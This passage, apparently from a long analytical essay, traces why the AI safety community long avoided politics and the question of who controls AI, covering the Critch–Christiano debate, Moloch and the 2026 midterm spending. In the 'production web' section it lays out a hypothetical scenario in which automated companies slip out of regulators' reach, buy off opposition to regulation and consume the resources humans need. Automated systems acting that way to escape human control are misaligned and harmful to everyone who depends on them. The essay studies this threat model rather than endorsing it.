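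LintzA wrote that there was only "a tiny amount of funding" for research that is necessarily political. Researchers and funders wanted to look non-partisan, and many donors preferred to support only non-partisan charities or were legally required to. This is fairly good evidence that a norm against campaigning also held back research. But it is one insider's impression, without figures, and the research LintzA had in mind was mostly about particular politicians and what they would do next. American law bars charities from campaigning for candidates, but they can still fund research on political questions, such as what happens to a state that no longer taxes wages.

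LintzA argued that most of the community should stay neutral while some members work openly within each party, as happens in successful lobbies. One reader thought people could discuss politics dispassionately on the forum if moderators were strict about tribal behaviour.

Ngo had called for something more ambitious, "sociopolitical thinking", in a 2024 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. By this he meant a historically grounded account of the forces that shape societies over decades. He divided the history of the movement and of AI safety into three waves. In the first, people worked out ideas, and in the second they founded organisations. In the third, they began to affect national politics, where a mistake can do harm on a huge scale. He thought the third wave required this kind of thinking, but said effective altruists had been bad at it. They thought about the long-term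 future of AI, but the next twenty years of politics felt less relevant to them.

Ngo's own attempt started from two trends: technology lets the most talented people affect far more of the world than before, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People who fear the first trend see AI as a source of anarchy, in which anyone might build a biological weapon, so they want central control. People who fear the second worry that a few officials or companies will control AI, so they want to spread it widely. Ngo thought both groups had a point and that good policy would need checks and balances, as a constitution does. This is a rough form of political economy, and it came some months before the disempowerment paper.

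The response to Ngo's talk shows why some people want to keep AI safety out of politics. Ngo had illustrated the talk with a list of environmentalism's failures and with Europe's slow economic growth, which he blamed on regulation. Many of the comments were about those examples. One person calculated that population growth alone, about 20% in the United States and 5% in the European Union from 2000 to 2022, explained almost all of the difference in economic growth. Others thought he was repeating right-wing talking points. Ngo replied that he was right-wing and had made some of the talk polemical on purpose, but he later conceded that putting so much environmentalism in a talk about AI was "probably a bit of an own goal". He could have avoided some of this dispute by following Yudkowsky's advice against unnecessary political examples. Commenters also improved the analysis by pointing out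 that the left's interest in breaking up large technology companies is itself a worry about concentrated power.

Other critics of restraint focus less on analysis than on how many supporters the field has. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) describes a San Francisco protest against the AI race that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and argues that the field needs allies who worry about jobs, surveillance and children. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, complained of the field's "anti-politics". He described job losses and data centres as symptoms, and the disease as unaccountable investors and executives concentrating power.

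The commentator Anton Leicht disagreed. He thought a popular movement might drop extinction risk in favour of demands that draw crowds, and that it could waste the field's expert credibility. A reader of the article wanted a movement too, but feared that this version would be left-wing and therefore useless while a right-wing government was in power.

The founder of Sapiens First, a new advocacy organisation, made a similar case on LessWrong in 2026. The founder wrote that populist anger about AI is coming anyway, so reformers and grassroots activists should use it together, even alongside people they dislike. The post's claims are brief, and at least one is wrong. It credits the Civil Rights Act to a conservative president, but Lyndon Johnson, who signed it, was a liberal Democrat. Neither Leicht's objection nor the founder's appeal has much bearing on research, because a field can decide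 whether to employ political scientists separately from whether to build a mass movement.

### The 2026 elections

By then some AI safety advocates had entered electoral politics. The EA Forum's *Electoral politics* page lists an October 2025 post, with a score of 103 points, that appealed for donations to Bores. Much of the fundraising was less visible. Raemon described several efforts over the previous year in which organisers circulated documents, messaged thousands of people and persuaded hundreds to give to candidates. A commenter on *Has EA given up on politics?* suspected that effective altruists who work in politics don't advertise the connection, so public records probably understate how many there are.

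Larger sums followed. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, is a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). It started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Public First, which supports stricter rules, started some months later to oppose it. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the nonprofit in the Public First network had raised more than $80 million by the end of June.

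Anthropic, the AI company, was one of its biggest donors. Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million in February, and the company gave another $20 million in July. It stipulated that the nonprofit could spend the money on public education and policy but not on influencing elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. In April the company formed a committee through which employees can fund candidates of both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Much of the money for AI safeguards thus comes from a company those safeguards would regulate, which is relevant to worries about capture.

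Using federal election records, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries, of which $21.3 million went on the contest over Bores alone. He lost. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives totals for the whole campaign:

| Network | Spending | Congressional candidates backed | Elected |
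|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 |
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Public First also supported a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee beat a progressive challenger in North Carolina.

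This bipartisan strategy did not keep AI from becoming a party issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres influenced important races as Democrats won control of Congress. Dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. The split was not complete, since Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI regulation after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million supporting him. One election can't settle the matter, but this one fits the reviewer's prediction that a prominent issue becomes partisan whatever safety advocates do.

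### Whether research followed

The campaigns have brought little visible research on political economy. Anthropic's February announcement presented the risks of AI as misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and systems that act outside their users' control. Kulveit and colleagues had said that much the same two risks motivated most existing work. AllMind's *Anthropic is donating $20 million to Public First Action*, a summary of the announcement, lists the policy priorities as transparency about models, federal governance, export controls on chips, and rules for biological and cyber risks, but not ownership, wages or the tax base. Inequality did become an election theme, but it came from candidates and from voters angry about data centres.

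Campaigning also didn't produce the existing theory of slow failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* came out in January 2025, months before either network started, and several of its predecessors date from years when the norm against politics was at its strictest. People in AI safety have thus done institutional research and campaigning independently of each other. If the taboo on politics had been the main obstacle to research on slow failure, more of that research should have followed once the taboo weakened. It may still come, since research takes longer than campaigning.

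## Whether researchers avoided the question of who controls AI

The politics norm mostly concerned parties, elections and the news. Some early AI safety researchers also kept quiet about who would control advanced AI and whose values it would serve. They thought the question mattered, but feared that companies and governments that took it seriously would start racing each other, so they treated AI as a problem that all of humanity shared. This silence is more relevant to slow structural failure than the politics norm is, because competition between firms and between states drives much of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

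### A goal nobody would need to fight over

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), written for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), set out what a "Friendly" AI should aim for. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would then act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow its programmers' orders or a list of moral rules.

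He explained the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but has not given him what he wants. The AI would correct for such mistakes for everyone at once, taking into account how people influence each other. It would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish among 10% of people could cancel a weak, confused preference among 60%. Ruling out a disaster would take less agreement than steering humanity towards one particular future.

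Yudkowsky called all this the "initial dynamic" because it was only a starting point. Once the AI had worked out what people wanted, they could end up with a legislature, a different kind of AI, or no AI, so they would not be permanently stuck with the programmers' first mistakes.

Yudkowsky said one of his aims was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic". He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagined a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. He argued that nobody else would advise a programmer to listen to Dennis, and that people have no reason to want a rule that rewards such claims unless they can put their own names in place of his. Yudkowsky also asked what al-Qaeda programmers, if they were careful enough to fear their own errors, would advise an atheist American Jew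 who was writing a superintelligence. Since telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world in the calculation. Yudkowsky decided to take that advice himself.

Yudkowsky had addressed the question of control at length and concluded that no group should have it. But he also thought arguing about it was mostly a distraction, because a designer's intentions would make no difference until someone solved the technical problem. In his view, an AI built by terrorists and one built by well-meaning university researchers would both fill the solar system with something worthless, and the researchers were more likely to build one first. He wrote that people kept returning to politics because shouting about it feels like progress to a mind that evolved in a small tribe. He gave a similar evolutionary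 explanation three years later in "Politics is the Mind-Killer", so his impatience with arguments about who controls AI is older than the politics norm.

The proposal would prevent a fight only if the people building the AI were willing to give up their own advantage. Yudkowsky set aside projects whose leaders just wanted to take over the world, and said he didn't know whether the cautious ones would still have anything to fight over. He also admitted that programmers' choices would have huge effects even if they meant to be fair, and he declared part of the essay obsolete two days after writing it. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the goal only for an extremely advanced AI that its makers are extremely confident they can align, which leaves out the weaker systems that come first. In a slow structural failure, there may also be no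 single moment when somebody could install a fair goal, because thousands of firms and agencies would each choose goals for their own systems.

### One AI and one set of operators

Ten years later, MIRI published a research agenda that many researchers took as a starting point for thinking about alignment. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced it that December, though Critch dates it to 2015. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how people can build an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, how they can specify good goals formally, and how they can make sure the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes.

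Critch later described this as the problem of aligning a single agent with a single principal, the person or group an agent acts for. Soares and Fallenstein wrote about "operators" whose preferences the system should learn, and added in a footnote that it might instead learn the preferences of all humans or all sapient creatures. They also warned that operators with total control over a superintelligence would hold unprecedented power, and said designers should consider systems that also act in the interest of all humanity. They largely set such questions aside as philosophical.

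Because of that label, the agenda had no place for questions about who would choose the operators, who could remove them, and what would make a company share control. Those questions belong to political science and economics at least as much as to philosophy. The revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), keeps both the warning and the decision to set it aside, but is slightly less political in one place. The original says that teams may have incentives to cut corners if they learn how to build powerful AI before they learn how to align it. The revision describes the same danger without mentioning the teams' incentives, though Soares and Fallenstein may only have been tidying the text.

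There were good reasons to start with the simple case of an AI that serves one person. Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few other people were studying, that were specific to alignment, and that nobody could safely leave to later AI systems. They compared their work with Claude Shannon's early description of an ideal chess program, which searches every possible sequence of moves. No computer can search them all, but programmers needed the idea before they could tell whether a practical shortcut was any good. Similarly, someone who can't get an AI to serve one person reliably is unlikely to get it to serve a hundred people who disagree. Critch thought the community had stayed with the simple case for too long, but he defended starting there. He wrote that a good mathematical education teaches people to start with the simplest example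 that isn't trivial.

The agenda did deal with relations between agents. Soares and Fallenstein discussed the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Standard causal reasoning recommends betrayal even to a program playing against an exact copy of itself, which will certainly make the same choice. They cited work on programs that can read each other's source code and cooperate without letting opponents exploit them. This work is a theory of cooperation between programs, but it leaves out owners, employees and voters.

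The simplification to one AI and one set of operators leaves out what a study of slow structural failure would have to examine, including rival firms that push each other to move faster and governments that gradually stop needing their citizens. The agenda was a sensible first step towards alignment, but a theory of slow failure would have needed a separate effort, which Critch thought the community had resisted making.

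### Critch's account of the silence

Critch had argued in several earlier works for more attention to what he called "multi/multi" dynamics, in which many powerful AI systems serve many different people or organisations. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* (June 2021), he reported that people around LessWrong were much harder to convince of this than AI researchers who cared about ethics but had no close ties to the community. More than one LessWrong reader had told him privately that a community so careful about its reasoning would have noticed if the subject mattered. Critch suspected that the community was biased. He labelled each part of his post as fact, experience or speculation.

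Critch said his history of this avoidance rested on "somewhat-publicly verifiable facts/trends". For a time, he wrote, influential thinkers in the community intentionally avoided discussing competition over AI. They feared that businesses and heads of state might start worrying about whose values powerful AI would represent and go to war with each other, "ideologically or physically". Critch said he had sometimes avoided the subject too. The worry was more plausible than it may sound now, because the Singularity Institute then supplied a significant share of public discussion about the future of AI.

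His main evidence was a remark that Yudkowsky made in a semi-private group and allowed him to share. Yudkowsky recalled a "vague sense of assumed common purpose" among people who thought about alignment before Elon Musk got involved. He said it was fragile and that he had to fight for it every time "some wise fool" asked, "Friendly to who?" He held Musk a little responsible for destroying it. But he conceded that it might have been inevitable that somebody much weaker would do the same, and that the real chance of cooperation may have been close to zero all along.

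This is the strongest evidence in the post, because the person who did most to shape the strategy is describing it himself. He pushed back when other people raised the question. But he had published his own answer in 2004, that the AI should be friendly to everyone, and he seems to have resisted treating the control of AI as a contest between sides. We can't tell from the remark how many people stopped asking, or whether any of them would otherwise have studied markets and states.

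Critch thought the reasons for silence no longer applied by 2021, since avoiding the subject on LessWrong would not merge OpenAI with DeepMind or undo what the American and Chinese governments had already said about AI. One commenter thought the silence had been a mistake from the beginning. They wrote that it was "blindingly obvious" in 1995 that competition would probably decide the outcome, and that trying to ignore it was "not an innocuous error".

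Some people still wanted to keep such arguments private. In *how to think about and deal with openai*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader favored keeping the subject out of public forums, because debate there would change nothing and might start a culture war. Another replied that many people who care about alignment read LessWrong and might change how they dealt with OpenAI. A third disagreed with the request for silence but thought it deserved a hearing, and was surprised that it had been voted down to −2 points at the time.

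### Habits from older arguments

Critch drew his next explanation from personal experience, which he said many readers probably shared. As a graduate student around 2010–2013, he often tried to persuade other students that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Many replied by asking who would get to decide how safe it should be, or whose values a safe AI would serve. Almost nobody who asked this suggested how different groups might solve the problem together, and the conversation moved away from extinction. He gradually became resistant to people who raised such questions.

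By 2015 Critch had come to think that conflicts between groups would affect existential risk, even at a technical level. When he said so to other people worried about AI, he often felt he met the same "immune response" he used to have himself. This could explain why the avoidance outlasted its original purpose. Someone who learned to hear "whose values?" as an evasion might keep hearing it that way, even from a colleague who took extinction seriously. But this explanation rests on Critch's memory of his own reactions and his impression of other people's.

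Critch labelled the section on politics "observation + speculation". To show how prominent "Politics is the Mind-Killer" was, he borrowed the h-index from academic publishing and counted 32 LessWrong posts that cited the essay and had at least 32 karma points each. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had not told anyone to stop thinking about politics, but suggested that readers who doubted their ability to stay sensible might avoid the subject to be safe. With less practice, they could get worse at thinking about it, and the community might come to attract people who already disliked politics.

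The count shows that many well-liked posts mention the essay, but a post attacking its influence counts as much as one that follows its advice. Critch gave no comparable figure for other popular essays. As further support, which he labelled as personal experience, he said that at least five people he respected in the community had told him they found it hard to think about topics on which their friends or colleagues disagreed with them. That difficulty could make someone avoid arguments about power, but it could equally make them avoid disputes about statistics or diet.

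*Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* also discusses MIRI's agenda, whose focus on a single agent and a single principal Critch treated as a publicly verifiable fact. He labelled it speculation that MIRI's friends and fans later defended this framing too strongly. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng publicly compared fears about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who had to keep insisting that powerful AI could be misaligned at all had less time to explain that society would also need ways to settle disagreements over how to use it.

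Critch also included evidence against his own thesis, which he listed among publicly verifiable facts. He wrote that Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria* was clearly an effort to help the community think about situations involving many agents. He gave MIRI's work on "reflective oracles" as another example, but thought it was probably too technical to have had much effect on wider discussion.

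His last explanation, which was unrelated to politics, was that in his experience people tend to ignore a problem, and even to believe it doesn't exist, until a solution seems plausible. MIRI had faced this for years when it tried to interest others in alignment. Research on helping AI systems cooperate was now in a similar position, although the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* had made a good start on defining the problems. If this is correct, researchers could have neglected the question of who controls AI for the same reason that outsiders neglected alignment.

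### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought Critch was combining two activities, which can be called analysing conflict and taking sides. Analysing conflict means studying how conflict affects people's ability to get things they all want, and using the findings to choose what to work on. An example is studying how a race between two companies makes both less careful. Taking sides means studying how actions shift the balance of power and how one ought to shift it, then acting on the conclusions, for example by planning to help the more responsible company win.

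He thought the alignment community analysed conflict a great deal but rarely took sides. By his rough estimate, less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, dealt with scenarios involving several AI systems, compared with 10–20% of the work in the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He added that these communities were nearly as interested in AI governance as in technical alignment, and far more interested in it than other AI researchers were.

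Christiano presented these figures as impressions. He wrote that the comparison was hard and that he wasn't sure of the number, though he would be surprised if it were below 10%. Nobody classified the papers or posts. The two shares also cover different kinds of material, since one is of a conference's proceedings and the other is of a loosely defined body of research and discussion. Even so, a gap of at least five times is large enough that the direction is probably right.

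A bigger difficulty is that Christiano's examples of community work were game theory among AIs, alignment schemes with several principals, ways for AIs to bargain, and designs that would let one organisation reassure another. A study of what happens to democracy when governments no longer need taxes from wages would not have fitted easily into any of these categories. So he could be right that the community analysed conflict far more than other AI researchers did, even if slow structural failure received little attention.

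Christiano had made an "explicit decision" to prioritize work that benefits everyone, especially avoiding catastrophes in which nobody gets what they want, so he did not regard the lack of taking sides as an oversight. He was sympathetic to both taking sides and analyzing conflict, but thought the altruistic case for more analysis was stronger. In his experience, arguments about who should have power derailed conversations about alignment perhaps ten times as often as analysis of conflict did. People outside the community pushed hard to turn such conversations into arguments about power, and he wanted to protect alignment as a separate project.

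Christiano also read Yudkowsky's remark differently, as a complaint that Musk had made decisions to change which group got power, not that people had analysed how a fight might go. This fits what Yudkowsky said about Musk, but it is less convincing for "Friendly to who?", because the people Yudkowsky resisted there were asking a question. The question could have been the start of a quarrel or a request for analysis, and someone determined to protect a sense of common purpose had reason to discourage either. Christiano's reading also doesn't refute Critch's statement that he and others had avoided discussing competition.

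### The missing link

Critch accepted that the community thought about the future of AI better than the average AI researcher did. He was comparing it with the people who would actually shape the future, many of whom are highly skilled at shifting the balance of power, and he thought the community mostly looked down on those skills. He saw weaknesses in understanding how power works, in deciding what to do about it, and in doing it. He was more confident that the weaknesses existed than he was in any explanation for them, but he thought the following process was probably at work in many people:

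1. They are very afraid of being manipulated.
2. They experience political action as manipulation, so they react to it with fear, disgust or anger.
3. Their avoidance of political action spreads to thinking about power at all.
4. This combines with the other causes in his post, such as the early focus on a single principal, and leaves too little thought about power and bargaining.

Critch thought the fear of manipulation also did some good, because it strengthened people's commitment to clear thinking, which in turn improved their understanding of power. He therefore wanted the community to keep that commitment while becoming less easily alarmed and making room for writing about power. He didn't want this to come at the expense of alignment research, and even encouraged readers to work for Christiano.

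Christiano found the first two steps plausible but called the third, the effect on analysis, "kind of a stretch". He wrote that analysing conflict involves thinking about politics, while taking sides mostly is politics. People who dislike doing something may also dislike talking about it, he wrote, but Critch had not shown this, so there was "certainly a missing link". Without the third step, fear of manipulation would explain why few safety researchers ran campaigns or backed one company against another, but not why few studied how automation might weaken a state's dependence on its people.

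Some evidence for the third step comes from outside the exchange. The LessWrong members who reported hostility to discussions of juries, democracy and political philosophy were describing an aversion to party politics that had spread to political theory. But a commenter on Critch's post pointed out that posts about voting theory, an openly political subject, were popular on LessWrong. Readers may have welcomed voting theory because it is also mathematical.

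A dispute over vocabulary in the same comment thread suggests that an argument's wording mattered. One reader thought Critch's argument was decent but said the phrase "power dynamics" would "correctly" lead many people to dismiss it unread. This reader considered political scientists' concept of power unhelpful for modelling how things work, and suggested "bargaining dynamics" instead. Another replied that power is partly circular, since A has power because B will do what A wants, but B's willingness depends on how much power B thinks A has. Beliefs about power can therefore change who has it, much as a rumour can start a stampede. The second reader doubted that existing formal tools could describe most important cases. A third thought they could, using the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining.

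If the first reader was typical, the community welcomed analysis of conflict in game theory but was suspicious of it in political science. That would reconcile much of what Critch and Christiano reported, since Christiano's examples of analysis were nearly all formal. But the reader's stated objection was that the concept explained little, and it didn't involve fear of manipulation. A preference for certain methods may therefore have kept people away from political economy, whatever they felt about politics.

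Another commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", steps that rivals take to reassure each other and lower the risk of war. The search found five mentions, which fits this reading. The commenter had written two of them, two were entries in bibliographies, and one was a substantial discussion of an outside paper on AI and international stability. One search for one phrase is weak evidence, but these measures are a standard part of diplomacy and directly relevant to a race between countries.

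One reader proposed a different psychological explanation. Rationalists and effective altruists tend to see political problems as mistakes that people can fix by reasoning together more often than as conflicts between opposed interests. The reader thought both attitudes were partly emotional defences, and that people with the first would be biased against the possibility that power matters. Unlike Critch's fear of manipulation, this bias would affect analysis directly. Someone else found this surprising, because the community's most famous scenario, in which an AI turns the world into paperclips, is about an enormous imbalance of power.

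### From silence to missing research

Critch and Christiano disagreed about the community as a whole, but neither disputed that it mostly avoided taking sides. Because one criticised this and the other defended it, their agreement is fairly good evidence that it happened. Critch's report of intentional silence is also credible, because he admitted taking part and Yudkowsky's remark supports him. The silence he reported is the only documented case in the exchange of people deliberately avoiding discussion of who controls AI.

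The effect on research is much less certain. One reader of *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* asked what the community had lost by trusting "Politics is the Mind-Killer" too much. Critch's post names no abandoned study and no author who gave up a subject. Several commenters gave ordinary reasons for working on other things. One considered the use of AI in a competitive world very important but had "nothing intelligent to say" about it. Another had chosen to specialise in aligning an AI with a single entity and left the rest to governance researchers. A third, who was excited about work on cooperation, said that disagreements over its priority came from particular claims, not from an aversion to political thinking. People don't always know their own motives, but these statements are the same kind of evidence as Critch's.

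Christiano's career is some evidence against the idea that avoiding political action prevents political thought. He had chosen not to prioritise shifting the balance of power, yet in 2019 he wrote the field's best-known early account of slow failure. Critch, who had once resisted questions about whose values AI would serve, published his own stories of failure among many competing AI systems. Critch said that there were exceptions, but that he was worried about "the average lesswrong reader" or the average researcher interested in alignment. His answer is reasonable, but neither he nor Christiano had surveyed average readers or researchers.

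Silence about who controls AI made most sense before OpenAI's launch in 2015, while people could still hope that AI developers shared a purpose. But work on slow structural failure remained scarce for almost another decade. If the early strategy caused that scarcity, something must have kept the avoidance going after its purpose had disappeared. Critch's "immune response" is a plausible explanation, and his own change of mind by 2015 suggests that individuals could lose it. Finding out how common this response was would require comparing what researchers wrote about power before and after 2015, and asking those who avoided the subject why they did.

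## What economic argument the community did and did not make

Some influential rationalists kept quiet about the race to build AI, but they and their readers wrote a great deal about competition in general. Several of the community's best-known essays explain how markets and governments can produce results that nobody in them wants. Most of the community's economic argument was about coordination failures, in which each party follows its own incentives and everyone ends up worse off. A theory of slow structural failure needs that analysis, but it also has to explain who owns AI, who can block a remedy and why governments look after their citizens, and the community wrote much less about those subjects.

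### Hanson, Moloch and bad equilibria

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described an economy in which "ems", human brains scanned and run as software, do the work. *Utopia in the Fog*, an EA Forum essay on futures with many AI systems, summarises this as a fast-growing economy dominated by ems, and judges it broadly good on roughly utilitarian values, as long as the ems are conscious. In Hanson's model an employer can copy a good worker at will, so wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy. People with bodies then have to live on what they own, and only those with assets such as land or shares can do very well. But Hanson was writing about copies of human minds, and readers who expected AI to come from machine learning may have thought the book had little to do with them.

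A more literary essay, Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), probably reached more people. Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked who keeps the current system going if everyone hates it, a question he found in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Ginsberg's answer was Moloch, an ancient god, and Alexander used the name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value.

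One of Alexander's fourteen examples is a clothing manufacturer who wants to pay his workers more. If he does, his prices go up, cheaper rivals take his customers and he goes bankrupt. His rivals may be just as kind, but none of them can raise wages without a guarantee that the others will too. Alexander found the same pattern in arms races, in cancer and in the spread of farming, which he thought may have made people's lives worse but let farmers displace everyone else. In each case somebody gains an advantage by sacrificing a shared value, and the others have to copy them or lose. Once everyone has sacrificed it, they are back where they started relative to each other.

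Alexander's argument is very close to a general theory of slow structural failure, and it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. One reader wrote that the essay had changed how they saw the world, because so much of what is wrong with it is "the fault of no one". Another was confused by it. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom directed, wrote in *Moloch*, a LessWrong post, that the institute might try to study the idea. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, called Alexander too pessimistic and argued that niceness could win if people were 95% selfish instead of 100%. A LessWrong commenter gave a practical example. Any scientist can praise colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average, which requires almost no sacrifice and gradually raises the standard without any agreement among scientists.

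Alexander also had a good example of somebody blocking a remedy, but he did not treat it as one. By his figures, the American government spent around $100 billion a year on subsidies to companies. He knew of nobody who defended these subsidies on principle, and he thought they survived because officials compete with each other and fear that cutting them would send corporate donations to their opponents. The officials may well be trapped, but the companies are not, since they receive the money and can use some of it to keep officials afraid of making cuts.

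His discussion of monarchy has a similar gap. Alexander thought people had unfairly maligned one argument for it, that a king has already won every competition and so no incentive can push him off course. He weighed this against the danger of tyranny. Several readers objected to the premise, writing that a ruler depends on generals, bureaucrats and party elites and has to keep competing to avoid being replaced. One recommended *The Dictator's Handbook*, a popular work of political science, and took from it that autocrats and elected leaders differ mainly in how many people they must satisfy. So some of Alexander's readers knew the kind of theory that explains what might happen when a government needs fewer people, but years passed before anyone in the community applied it to AI at length.

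Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is more systematic. It offers three explanations for why a society stays stuck with something that people know to be bad. The people who decide may gain little from a fix, or lose by it. They may be unable to tell which of their advisers are right. Or the system may be broken in several places, so that nobody can repair it unless many others act at the same time. The first explanation is quite close to the question of who blocks a remedy. But Yudkowsky mainly wanted to know when someone can reasonably trust their own judgement over that of the experts, and he used the theory to predict where experts will fail, not to work out how anyone could overcome the people who benefit from the problem.

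### The production web

Andrew Critch applied this style of argument to AI in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who is at the front.

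His main story begins when technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software turns out to do nearly all of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry. The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they increasingly make them with each other. Mining, construction, power and robotics firms form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They abandon ordinary banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Consumers get plenty of very cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people agree that the web is not serving them, they depend on it too much to stop it. It eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen people need to live.

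Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another the banks automate and survive. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives events. He concluded that fixing individual AI systems is necessary but might not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the pressure and create ways for companies to cooperate.

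The post did well, with 271 points, 64 comments and one review listed on Critch's author page. More than fifty later posts link to it, including the announcements of votes and prizes in LessWrong's review of 2021, part of an annual series in which members reassess older posts. Christiano's post on slow failure scored higher. Members clearly did not punish authors for writing about markets that slip out of human control.

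Critch also described how people might resist a remedy. In the version with automated banks, countries with strict rules have to loosen them or fall behind. Governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a faster version, automated organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

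Critch had much less to say about who owns the companies. In his scenario, workers leave with generous retirement packages, board members are worried and overwhelmed, and no group gets rich at the expense of another. One commenter asked why a company serving its shareholders would maximise production. When the conversation turned to employees who feel used by their employers, someone replied that the economy does serve capitalists and managers better than ordinary workers. They called this a "really important and common complaint" but said it did not point to a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and harms nobody. The reply was a fair comment on Critch's thesis, and it also shows how a discussion about coordination can set distribution aside even when somebody raises it.

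Critch expected organisations that only want more resources to outcompete those that also care about people. Christiano doubted the economics and thought the first kind would win "very, very slowly", because looking after people costs so little. He estimated that if people saved 99% of their income on average and he saved 95%, his share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000 times larger. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the fall is closer to a third, which helps his case. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little, and that he couldn't tell what had happened to taxes in Critch's story. Critch answered that careless, power-seeking subcultures would spread because others would copy them to keep up. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how that would work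 between American and Chinese industries.

Another reader wondered why the automated chief executives, if they really served their boards, wouldn't warn them about the danger and negotiate a pact with other companies. That would solve the problem if every company wanted a pact, but not if some expected to do better without one.

In the same exchange, Christiano said he was sceptical of most of the research Critch wanted. Critch said this scepticism was a major reason he expected researchers worried about existential risk to keep neglecting the subject for "the next 3-5 years at least". The disempowerment paper came out a little under four years later. The exchange is useful evidence because Critch had blamed an aversion to politics elsewhere, but here he blamed a disagreement about which projects would work, and Christiano had plainly thought about the economics.

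He also had an unusual complaint about the field, which was that too few technical researchers were studying processes like the production web. He wrote that, among people concerned with existential risk, those discovering such processes were mostly researchers from the humanities and social sciences. He had only recently learned that sociologists use "field" to mean an arena in which surrounding structure explains what people do.

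### Politics as error

In *Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), Alexander built on a commenter's distinction to give the community its best-known terms for two ways of thinking about politics. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine. They think the state is ill and people disagree about the diagnosis because the problem is hard, so people need evidence and open debate. Conflict theorists treat politics as a war between groups with different interests, usually a rich elite and everyone else. They think debate matters only a little, as it does when an employee asks for a raise, because the result depends mostly on each side's power.

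A mistake theorist who finds a good policy tries to persuade people that it is good, whereas a conflict theorist thinks that, whatever the right policy is, "the powerful will never let anyone implement it". In the conflict theorist's view, the powerful may bribe the experts or ignore them.

Alexander wrote that his blog had been "Hard Mistake Theory Central", meaning that he blamed political problems on the difficulty of the questions. He still thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful view, but he was less sure than before and said he had been wrong to treat conflict theorists as making a simple error. He noted that the blog attracted readers from across the political spectrum except Marxists, and suggested that this might be his own doing. In one of the post's 1,022 responses, a reader agreed that his posts on subjects such as the minimum wage had suffered because he hadn't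 considered that supposed experts might be corrupt.

One critic, who had already accused Alexander of denying the importance of conflict, quoted a passage on the quarrels in Silicon Valley in *Blind spot* (2018). It included the line "Nobody has any real policy disagreements", which the critic called an "epic blindness". Another critic challenged the example Alexander had used to show why mistake theorists value open debate. Alexander had imagined a hospital whose owner, the drug company Pfizer, fires doctors who prescribe other companies' drugs. In *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), this critic argues that the example supports conflict theorists, because people would be right to distrust experts controlled by a powerful company.

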